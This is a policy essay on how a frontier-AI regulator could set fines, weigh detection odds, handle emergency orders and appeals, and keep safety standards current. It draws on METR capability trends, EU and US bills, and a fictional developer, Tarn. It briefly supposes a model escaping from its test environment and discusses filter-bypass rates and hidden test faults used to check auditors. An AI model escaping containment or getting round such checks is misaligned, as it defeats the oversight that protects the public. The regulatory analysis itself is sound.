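The figure for SB 53 comes from Knowledgelib's *US AI Regulation*, and the figures for the federal bill come from the U.S. House of Representatives text and the Office of Rep. Trahan. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act also capped fines at $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

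Two Senate bills would set minimum daily fines. Senator Warner's bill of July 2026 would charge at least $100,000 for each day a model remains available in breach of the bill's rules, as PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would charge at least $1 million a day. A minimum stops a friendly official from settling for a token sum, but it also applies to a small company that made an honest mistake.

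### What a fine would cost Anthropic

The Hawley–Blumenthal fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but Anthropic's revenue suggests otherwise.

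The same fine would be severe for a smaller company. It would equal 22% of the revenue of the smallest "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, and Tarn, the invented coding company, would owe more than it earns. Prosecutors could also multiply the fine by charging several violations at once, though they would have to prove each one.

A cap set as a percentage of turnover treats companies of different sizes more evenly. Three per cent of $68 billion is about $2 billion. But the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was typical of the year, the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 would be about $170 million. Legislators could fix this by using turnover from the latest four quarters.

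### How the chance of detection changes the result

A company that considers breaking a rule should multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it:

expected fine = chance of detection × fine

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size could save $100 million a year by neglecting the containment of its tests.

| Fine | Certain detection | 1 chance in 4 | 1 chance in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |
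| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $91 million | $18 million |
| 3% of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | $510 million | $102 million |

A single $1 million fine would never outweigh the savings. The daily fine would outweigh them only if the chance of detection were above 27%, and the percentage fine only if it were above about 5%. These figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, even the percentage fine would need a 49% chance of detection.

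The faults planted to test auditors would also let the regulator estimate the chance of detection. If auditors find one in five, the expected total of daily fines over a year is $73 million, which is too little. If better searches raise the detection rate to two in five, the expected total rises to $146 million. Doubling the daily fine would produce the same increase, but better searches would also uncover more real faults. A legislature would therefore be making a mistake if it raised the maximum fine but left the regulator with too few inspectors.

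No fine can match the harm from a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. On the earlier estimate, a catastrophe that killed 10,000 people would cost $100 billion, well above Anthropic's yearly revenue. The regulator should therefore penalize companies for neglecting precautions, such as by skipping a test or deleting a log, before anyone is hurt.

The FRONTIER Act sets the fine for failing to register far too low. A developer would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a breach that makes all its other breaches harder to find.

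### Paying to ignore an emergency order

A successful model may earn much more than a fine of $10 million a day. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, it would earn about $93 million a day. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, the company would collect about $4.2 billion from the model and pay $450 million in fines for a single continuing violation.

Besides the fine, the bill requires the court to order a company to comply if the Attorney General shows that it has breached an order or is about to. The government need not prove irreparable harm, though it normally would have to. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep raising the fines. Congress could make the original penalty more useful by setting it at $10 million or twice the model's daily revenue, whichever is higher.

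### When individuals should be liable

Under the bill, anyone who wilfully breaches an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of prison would probably influence an executive's decision more than the company's fine, because an executive can't treat prison as a business expense.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for liability and criminal penalties for AI companies. It is hard to decide which conduct deserves them. If engineers could go to prison for leaving a connection open by mistake, they would stop writing down their mistakes, and the regulator would lose its best evidence.

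British banking rules show how to hold managers responsible without making every error a crime. Banks must name a senior manager for each important area, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready. An AI developer that relies on an outside testing company needs someone with the same responsibility.

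If the law holds a named manager responsible, a company might give the title to a safety officer who has no power to stop a test and who could become a scapegoat. The law should therefore assign responsibility to whoever can make that decision. It should also forbid the company from paying the manager's fine. Criminal penalties should be limited to deliberate acts, such as lying to the regulator, destroying logs or defying an emergency order.

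### Who imposes the fine

The European Commission decides on fines itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal Attorney General would have to sue, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue as well. But if the federal Attorney General sued over an IVO-related breach, states could not start their own cases against the company for that breach, and existing state cases would pause. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Such a settlement should require a judge's approval, after the states have had a chance to object.

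Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill, would let the Secretary impose fines directly, after notice and a hearing. PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026) gives the maximum as $2 million per violation per day. Imposing fines directly would be quicker, but it may be unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A developer would probably claim the same right, although a court might decide that breaches of reporting duties are too different from fraud for it to apply.

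Moran's bill also has a sensible safeguard for candid companies. In a case against a developer, the government could not use material that the developer created only to prepare an incident report. It could still use the underlying logs, because they would exist without the report.

### Answering the European Commission

The EU's procedural rules set out what happens before a fine. They took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

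Suppose the Commission believes that Tarn gave it a false list of outside connections. It sends Tarn preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and the evidence for it. Under the European Commission regulation, Tarn then has at least 21 days to answer in writing. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, and supporting evidence can go in annexes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

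Tarn can also see the evidence against it. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom Tarn names in advance, can normally read the other documents in full but may not show them to Tarn. This lets an expert check whether the Commission treated Tarn's competitors more leniently, without revealing the competitors' training methods to Tarn. The internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel stay closed.

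Twenty-one days may be too short for this. The outside experts have a week to ask for a version of a document that Tarn's own engineers can read. If they ask on day 7 and the Commission takes two weeks to answer, the answer arrives on day 21, the last day of the minimum period. The Commission could avoid this by starting the period only when the experts can see the file. It should also offer an oral hearing, as it does in competition cases. The AI regulation provides only for written answers, but a disagreement about how to grade a test is much easier to resolve when the two sides' experts can question each other.

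The secrecy arrangement also has a weakness. An outside expert who later joins Tarn or a competitor must tell the Commission about the job and confirm that they no longer have the documents, but they will still remember what the documents said. A one-year ban on joining a direct competitor would be reasonable in an industry with so few specialists.

### How long a company can remain at risk

Without a time limit, a developer might have to defend decisions that no current employee remembers. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access to a model or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, subject to the ten-year limit. The period is paused while a court considers the Commission's decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

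These limits can reward companies for hiding violations. If Tarn lied to the Commission once in January 2027 and nobody suspected anything until February 2032, it could argue that the period had expired. The general US federal limit for civil penalties is also five years, and the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the period starts with the violation, even if the government discovers it later. A frontier-AI statute should pause the limitation period for as long as a company hides the evidence.

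### The hearing under the FRONTIER Act

At an expedited hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to hand over all the information behind the order, along with any technical assessment. The Secretary would also bear the burden of proof, which is fair because the government has already stopped the model.

However, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", which the section on emergency orders does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company from government work, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A court might read the bill the same way. That would be a sensible standard for the first few weeks of an order, but the Secretary should need stronger evidence to renew it for months.

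The Secretary would also be judging an order the Secretary had issued, and could choose the hearing officer. An officer from outside the department would be better. The hearing provisions lack the EU's rule limiting sensitive evidence to named outside counsel, so if the case against Tarn relied on a competitor's test results, the Secretary would have to show them to Tarn or leave them out. Congress could copy the EU rule.

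### How courts review technical judgments

Before a final order, a developer could go to court only to claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days, and could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful.

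Under this standard, the judge checks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the result, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. In *Baltimore Gas*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field. A judge would therefore be reluctant to decide whether 12 successful attacks in 400 show that a filter is dangerous. But the judge could reject an order that ignored the retest, or that contradicted the department's own technical assessment without explanation.

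From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may consider the agency's view. If Congress clearly gives an agency the power to define a term, the court checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

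Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would probably defer to the Secretary on how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but not on the meaning of "imminent". The Secretary could have excellent test results and still lose because the judge read that word more narrowly. Congress should either define the word or expressly let the Under Secretary define it by regulation.

*Loper Bright* also shows why a law that puts evaluators inside a developer should specify who pays for them. The case began with a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The statute allowed the observers but didn't clearly require these boats to pay for them.

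Courts can also reject a false explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a Commerce Secretary's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason appeared contrived. A developer suspended for refusing a political demand could rely on that case if it could obtain the department's emails.

European judges similarly avoid replacing the Commission's technical assessment with their own, but check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. Appeals can be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's General Court did not annul the fine until 2022. An AI model would probably be out of use before a case that long ended.

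### Whether an appeal should pause an order

A fine can wait until the appeal is decided, because the company can pay it later with interest. Whether an appeal should pause an order is harder to decide. Pausing every order automatically would let a developer keep a dangerous model running by filing an appeal, but if orders could never be paused, a mistaken official could ruin a harmless product before a judge reviewed the case.

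The costs of the two errors can guide the choice. A 45-day suspension cost $3 billion in the earlier example, so keeping the order in force through a 60-day appeal would cost $4 billion. Suppose that, if the regulator is right about the danger, letting the model run for those 60 days creates a 10% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe.

| | The order is right | The order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The order stays in force | $4 billion | $4 billion |
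| The appeal pauses the order | $10 billion on average | Nothing |

If q is the chance that the order is right, pausing it causes an expected loss of q × $10 billion. The order should stay in force if that loss is more than $4 billion, which happens when q is above 40%. For a danger that could kill a million people, the threshold falls to 0.4%. For one that could kill 100, the expected harm is only $100 million, so a total suspension would cost too much even if the order were right, and the regulator should have chosen a narrower restriction.

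Similarly, under British workplace law, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. A frontier-AI law could treat orders for ordinary repairs like improvement notices and emergency orders like prohibition notices, while keeping the temporary limits on a faulty model in place during any appeal.

The FRONTIER Act rightly does not let an appeal automatically pause an emergency order, but it restricts the judge too much. American courts usually decide whether to pause a government decision by considering who will probably win and what harm each side would suffer. The bill appears to let the judge pause a final order only after determining that it is unlawful. In the $100 billion example, a judge who thought there was a 70% chance the order was wrong should pause it, but might have to leave it in force until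 the case was nearly over. A final order lasts 90 days before renewal, so it could lapse before then.

A better rule would let the judge weigh both risks and pause only part of an order, for example by letting the developer serve customers whose identity it has checked. A mistaken suspension that costs $3 billion over 45 days costs about $67 million a day, so a technical adviser who helps the court decide a week sooner would be well worth paying for.

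The presumption should reverse when the effects of obeying an order can't be undone. If the regulator orders a developer to delete a model's weights or publish a trade secret, winning an appeal after complying would be worthless. The court should pause such an order until it has ruled, and require the developer to keep the weights locked away in the meantime.

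## Keeping standards current through independent scientific review

A standard can hold up on appeal even if it was written for models that nobody uses any more. The regulator therefore has to review its standards regularly, and how often depends on how fast models improve and how long a review takes.

### How quickly a standard ages

The evaluator METR rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the growth would be:

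- over one year: 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = about 10 times
- over two years: 2^(24 ÷ 3.6) = about 100 times

Suppose a standard demands stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks that each take a specialist 40 hours. If attack skills grew at METR's rate, a model family that could complete half of the four-hour tasks at one January review would reach the 40-hour threshold by the next January. A regulator that reviewed models only every two years would find out about a year late.

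Models don't become ten times more dangerous each year, because a task that takes ten times as long isn't ten times as harmful, and the danger also depends on what a model can reach and how good defences are. Other abilities may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A standard on manipulation or biology may therefore become outdated at a different rate, and nobody has measured that rate as well.

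Some requirements rarely need updating. A rule that test machines must have no outside connection works as well for next year's model as for this year's. The filter limit of 1 successful attack in 100 is less durable, because each answer that gets through is more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable.

The trend is also more reliable than any single reading. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put a year's growth at a factor of about 8 to 13. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress. A rule that applies "once the horizon passes 20 hours" could therefore take effect about four months too early or too late.

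### Tests wear out first

A test is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build new ones.

A forecast by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how confusing capability estimates can be. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the test was nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, using new and harder tasks, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is close to her first guess, although the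 change in tasks makes the comparison rough. A regulator that rewrote its limits in March would have relied on an estimate that could have been five times too low.

Replacing a test is expensive. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. At METR's rate, doubling the length of the tasks would keep the test useful for only another 3.6 months. Keeping it useful for an extra year would require tasks ten times as long, and the human attempts alone would cost over $10 million, a tenth of the $100 million budget considered earlier.

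Models can't yet do this work in place of people. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A regulator therefore needs to budget for people to write tests. It also shouldn't make every rule depend on comparing models with humans, and should test the safeguard or the containment directly where possible.

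### A review from start to finish

An ordinary review could run as follows:

1. In weeks 1 to 4, the regulator calls for evidence and adds what it has learned from its own audits and incident reports.
2. By week 12, independent scientists publish an assessment of which parts of the standard still work, which don't, and how sure they are.
3. By week 15, the regulator publishes a draft of the new text.
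4. Until week 20, anyone can comment.
5. By week 26, the regulator publishes its decision, with an answer to each of the scientists' recommendations and to the main objections.
6. Developers have until week 39 to adapt.

Nine months is quick by most governments' standards, but at METR's rate the horizon would grow almost sixfold between the call for evidence and the day the rule applies. The scientists should therefore forecast in writing what models will be able to do by week 39, and the regulator should set the limit for those models. The next review can then check the forecast. If the forecasts are always too low, the cycle is too long or the scientists are too cautious.

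The scientists' assessment and the decision should be separate documents. Scientists can judge whether a test still measures cyberattack skill, but how much help to attackers the public should tolerate is a political question. If officials answer both in one document, they can present an unpopular compromise as a scientific finding.

Secrecy makes a published assessment harder to trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator's scientists should do the same, and a second group with the same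 access should check any conclusion that depends heavily on secret evidence.

### Early reviews and temporary standards

Some events should start a review at once:

- A developer that met the standard has a serious incident anyway.
- The best model completes over 90% of a required test, or the upper end of its estimated ability is more than ten times the lower end.
- Two approved assessors reach opposite verdicts on the same model.
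- A developer reports a sharp rise in how much of its research AI does without people.

The first is the most informative because it shows that compliance wasn't enough. Cotra's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours would have met the second.

ARI proposes that developers file confidential figures every three months on how much of their computing goes to autonomous AI research and how much of the output a person examines. They would report any material change within four business days. These figures would give the earliest warning, since tests measure only models that already exist. ARI wants them because it considers automated research the capability most likely to advance faster than a fixed review cycle can track. If automated research halved METR's doubling time, a year's growth would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

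Even an early review takes months, so the regulator also needs temporary standards. If a model escaped from testing, for example, the regulator might require every developer to check its test machines for outside connections every hour. The requirement would start within a week and end after six months. ARI would cover such gaps with emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Such an order suits one dangerous model, but when several developers share a weakness, the regulator needs a rule that binds them all and lets them keep working.

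The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has a similar power. It can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face "grave danger", and should replace it with a permanent one within six months. The agency used this power only about ten times in its first fifty years, and courts blocked most of the standards that were challenged. For AI, the legal test could be easier to meet if the law limited temporary standards to cheap precautions. The regulator should be able to renew a temporary standard no more than once, or it will have little reason to finish the ordinary review.

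### The five-year review of American air standards

The closest long-running test of this idea is the US Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common outdoor air pollutants, including ozone and fine particles. The limits that protect health must include "an adequate margin of safety".

A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42, The Public Health and Welfare* requires the EPA's Administrator to complete a thorough review of air-quality standards every five years, and allows earlier reviews. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), an independent committee of seven, must conduct its own review on the same cycle and recommend changes. Its members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. The committee also identifies where more research is needed.

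The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) describes the usual steps. EPA staff publish a plan, a summary of new research, an estimate of the health risks and a paper on the policy options. CASAC and members of the public comment during this work. The Administrator then proposes to keep or change the limit, takes more comments and decides.

### Missed deadlines

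The reviews routinely take longer than five years, and one ozone review took about seven. For fine particles, Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013) records that environmental groups had to sue before the EPA agreed to a timetable. In 2005 CASAC recommended a limit of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA chose 15 in October 2006, four years after the deadline. In 2009 a court sent the decision back, partly because the agency had not shown that the limit left an adequate margin of safety for children and other vulnerable people.

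The carbon monoxide limit went longer without a review. A court decision carried by the legal publisher ELR records that the EPA conceded it was breaking its duty to review the limit, which it had last examined in 1994. The EPA finished the next review in 2011, and by April 2026 the one after that was about ten years late. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) lists the reviews for ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and lead as overdue too, so only the review for fine particles is on schedule.

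Environmental groups used to sue over such delays. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that they have stopped because they expect the present administration to use a review to produce a result they consider worse. A deadline that only a lawsuit can enforce doesn't work when the people who would normally sue prefer the old standard.

The EPA misses deadlines under other parts of the Clean Air Act as well. *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, looked at three programmes, including the air standards, from 1993 to 2013. It found 196 of 200 rules late, by an average of more than five and a half years. *Air Pollution*, earlier testimony by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the agency had missed 198 of 247 deadlines under the Act's 1990 amendments. EPA officials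 blamed the time they spent consulting outsiders, as well as technical and legal problems that nobody had fully anticipated.

A frontier-AI law should therefore say what happens when a review is late. One option is for test results to expire after a year unless the scientists have confirmed that the test still works. Developers would then want the regulator to finish the review on time, because they would need valid results to show compliance. Blocking a model because officials were slow would be unfair, so if the review is late, an outside laboratory should reassess the model using its best current test.

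The EPA has shown that it can review standards faster, but with less specialist advice. In 2018 the agency set out to complete the ozone and particle reviews before the end of the president's term, as E&E News' *Pruitt outlines plan to overhaul Clean Air Act reviews* reported. It planned to finish the ozone review in about two and a half years, partly by releasing the draft research summary and the draft options paper almost together. It also disbanded the panel of specialists on particles. CASAC replied that the evidence went beyond the expertise of its seven members and that the research summaries were not comprehensive enough.

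In December 2020, the EPA kept its existing particle limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter. The next administration cut it to 9 in 2024, and the current one has asked a court to cancel the cut. A regulator that needs to move quickly should shorten the waits between steps and leave scientists enough time for their review.

### Replacing the scientists

CASAC's advice is influential. A lawyer writing in Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court. That gives each administration a strong reason to choose the committee's members carefully. Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that CASAC's panels worked quietly for nearly thirty years, until the committee sharply criticised several EPA decisions.

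Since then, administrations of both parties have removed members. NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* reports that the first Trump administration dismissed CASAC members and dismantled expert panels. President Biden's EPA dismissed the Trump appointees in 2021, saying it had to "reverse deficiencies" in the process. Two of them returned, The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reports. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the whole committee to undo what it called the politicisation of the Biden years.

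In March 2026 the EPA named seven new members, including two from industrial companies and two from state agencies. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) presents the state appointments as giving the agency's fellow regulators a stronger voice. E&E News' *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers* had counted 64 nominees. Many were academics, but Reilly and Guillén (2026) point out in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that none of the seven chosen is an academic researcher. Academics usually hold most of the seats.

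An ophthalmologist now holds the physician's seat. Joselow (2026) reports that for fifty years it had gone to lung doctors, heart doctors and others who had studied the effects of air pollution. The appointment satisfies the statute, which requires only a physician. A law on frontier AI should specify the relevant expertise, such as published research on evaluating models or on computer security, because someone with neither could still qualify as "a computer scientist".

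The makeup of the panels varies. On the EPA's broader Science Advisory Board, which the administration also replaced, 21 of the 37 new members come from academia, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026).

The gap between committees may matter as much as who sits on them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the new CASAC held its first public meeting on 22 July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals. If a panel on frontier AI stopped work for that long, the time horizon would grow thirtyfold at METR's rate before the panel met again. A statute should keep existing members in place until their successors take office.

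### ISO and European standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Writing a new standard typically takes about three years. ISO's standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023, so its first review may not come until 2028.

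Five years is tolerable for that standard, because it mostly covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. Five years would be far too long for a collection of attacks on a filter. But the ISO vote has one advantage over the American air reviews, because members have to decide whether to keep an old standard, whereas an EPA limit stays in force as long as the agency does nothing.

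When a legal duty depends on standards that a committee has yet to write, the duty can be delayed, as happened in the European Union. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Most of the legal duties for those systems were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them, partly because the standards weren't ready. According to Uuk, one of them, the duty to assess how a system affects people's rights, will now start on 2 December 2027.

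These committees work by consensus among companies, governments and other groups, so their standards are widely acceptable but slow to produce. A frontier-AI regulator could adopt their finished standards on management and security and write its own tests for dangerous abilities. It should also set a simple rule that applies until a better one is ready.

### Reviews under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and update them where necessary. That interval is sensible, but each update would have to go through the ordinary federal notice-and-comment process, which often takes more than a year for a complicated rule, so one review could begin before the previous one had changed anything. Federal law lets an agency skip the comment stage for "good cause", but judges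 interpret that narrowly, so Congress should add to the bill an express power to issue temporary standards.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds that decide which developers are covered every two years. The Under Secretary would have to publish the result and the reasons, and any change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The review must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill permits only increases. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a new model in 2028 could have the same dangerous abilities as a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations, using only a quarter as many, and the law would not cover it.

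ARI's plan handles this better. Its regulator would adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle as it became a worse guide and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

The bill would also require each IVO to explain in its licence application how its methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technical change made those methods obsolete for verifying that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. Outdated methods should have a consequence, but immediate revocation is too blunt. An IVO whose best test had just become saturated would have a reason to hide that. If all the IVOs used the same test, the Under Secretary might have to revoke every licence in the same week, leaving the largest developers with nobody to assess them.

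A better rule would require an IVO to report a failing method within a month, use a stricter check in the meantime, and replace the method within, say, 90 days. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence only if the IVO missed that deadline or concealed the problem. The bill provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, whose stated job is to advise on granting and revoking licences. These panels could also judge when a method has become obsolete, and Congress should have them publish an assessment before each yearly review of the framework rules.

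### The EU's scientists and its Code of Practice

The EU's scientific panel has up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. The panel sends alerts about dangerous models and advises the AI Office on testing methods and on which models pose systemic risk. Its size allows it to include specialists in most of the relevant fields, which CASAC's seven members could not cover without help.

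The panel's weakness is that the AI Act does not require it to review the standards on a schedule. It can warn about a model without ever reporting that a test no longer works. In November the AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a survey of recent changes in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission could make this a regular review by publishing the survey every year, with the panel's opinion on what it means for current requirements.

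The AI Office also has a post for a lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to keep its work on models scientifically sound. An adviser inside the office can correct a bad test faster than a panel of 60, which has to meet first. But the adviser is a Commission employee, so the role can't replace outside review. If the adviser and the panel disagree about a test, both opinions should be public.

The EU can update some of its rules faster than others. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Code of Practice is even easier to change because it is voluntary. The AI Office expects to review it at least every two years, which puts the first review at around July 2027. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow a hundredfold between the Code's publication and that date.

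The Code partly avoids this problem by specifying "state-of-the-art" methods in many places. A developer that still uses a 2025 test in 2027 may therefore fall short even if nobody has edited the Code. But a company and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is. The panel could settle many of those disputes by publishing a quarterly list of methods it no longer considers adequate. Such a list is easier to agree on and keep current than a list of adequate methods.

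### Scientists with industry ties

Industry ties complicate the choice of scientific reviewers, as they do the hiring of inspectors. Of the 18 writers and advisers named in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, two moved to frontier developers after doing the work, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. There is no sign that the moves affected what they wrote, but a check on the day of appointment would not have revealed either tie.

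Banning everyone with ties to AI developers would exclude too many experts, so a panel might instead have nine voting members, at least six of whom have received no money from a developer in the past three years. These independent members could come from statistics, computer security, biology and accident investigation, where fewer experts depend on AI companies. Up to three others could have past ties to developers but no current shares in them. Developers' scientists would give evidence and answer questions but not vote. Panel members would follow the same rules as the regulator's staff on discussing jobs with developers.

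CASAC's history suggests that one official shouldn't appoint the whole panel. Long, staggered terms would help. If nine members served nine years each, with one leaving every year, a president would choose only four of them in a four-year term. But nine years is a very long time in this field, and some members would lose touch with the research. Three-year terms would work better, provided that the regulator, the National Academy of Sciences and the leaders of both parties in Congress each chose some of the members. Appointments would still be political, but no single election would replace the whole panel.

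### Publishing disagreement

A panel that must agree on its advice will tend to settle on vague wording. The US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee shows that a committee can give advice while being open about its disagreements. In 2019 its members could not reach consensus on whether the evidence supported a causal link between fine particles and death. In 2023 James Boylan, who runs Georgia's air programme, was the only member to oppose tightening the ozone limit of 70 parts per billion, and anyone reading the advice can see that and consider his reasons.

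Frontier AI will probably produce more disagreement, since even people looking at the same records can interpret them differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Each panel member should therefore give a numerical estimate where possible. If seven scientists think a test misses 5% of dangerous models and two think it misses 40%, reporting that "the panel has moderate confidence" hides the most useful information. The regulator could keep the test but require a second one until it is clear why the scientists disagree.

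Developers will quote dissents in court. This is a real drawback, but a regulator that has answered the dissent in its decision is in a much stronger position than one whose internal disagreement comes out during a lawsuit. Dissents also help the regulator check the panel over time. If the minority's forecasts keep proving right, the regulator should give them more weight and examine how it chose the members in the majority.

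### Frequent change and legal certainty

A standard that changes too often is hard to obey and enforce. If pass marks changed every quarter with three months' notice, Tarn, the fictional coding company, would always be preparing for the next version while inspectors checked the current one. The regulator can avoid this by updating some parts of a standard more often than others.

| Part | Regular review | Notice before a change |
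|---|---|---|
| Legal duties and the risks they cover | Every 5 years | 1 year |
| Pass marks, such as 1 attack in 100 | Every year | 3 months |
| Test methods | Every 6 months | 1 month |
| Secret questions and collections of attacks | Before each test | None |

Tarn could then plan its staff and budget around duties that stay the same for years. It would know the pass mark months ahead, and only the questions would be a surprise. The intervals are judgement calls, and the early triggers would override them.

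Tarn also needs to know what happens to a model that passed under the old rule. Normally it should be able to keep the model in use until the next scheduled assessment or for six months, whichever comes first. If the scientists find that the old test missed something dangerous, the regulator should order a retest at once but shouldn't fine Tarn for relying on the rule then in force. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 2012, when it set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice of a stricter indecency policy.

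Companies will ask for longer notice than they need. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day notice period is reasonable for raising a coverage threshold, which only removes duties. It would be too long for a stricter test, because the time horizon would triple in that time. The regulator could ask each developer what it must change and how many days that takes, then compare the answers. If four companies say they need 30 days and one says it needs 200, the regulator should require the outlier to explain why.

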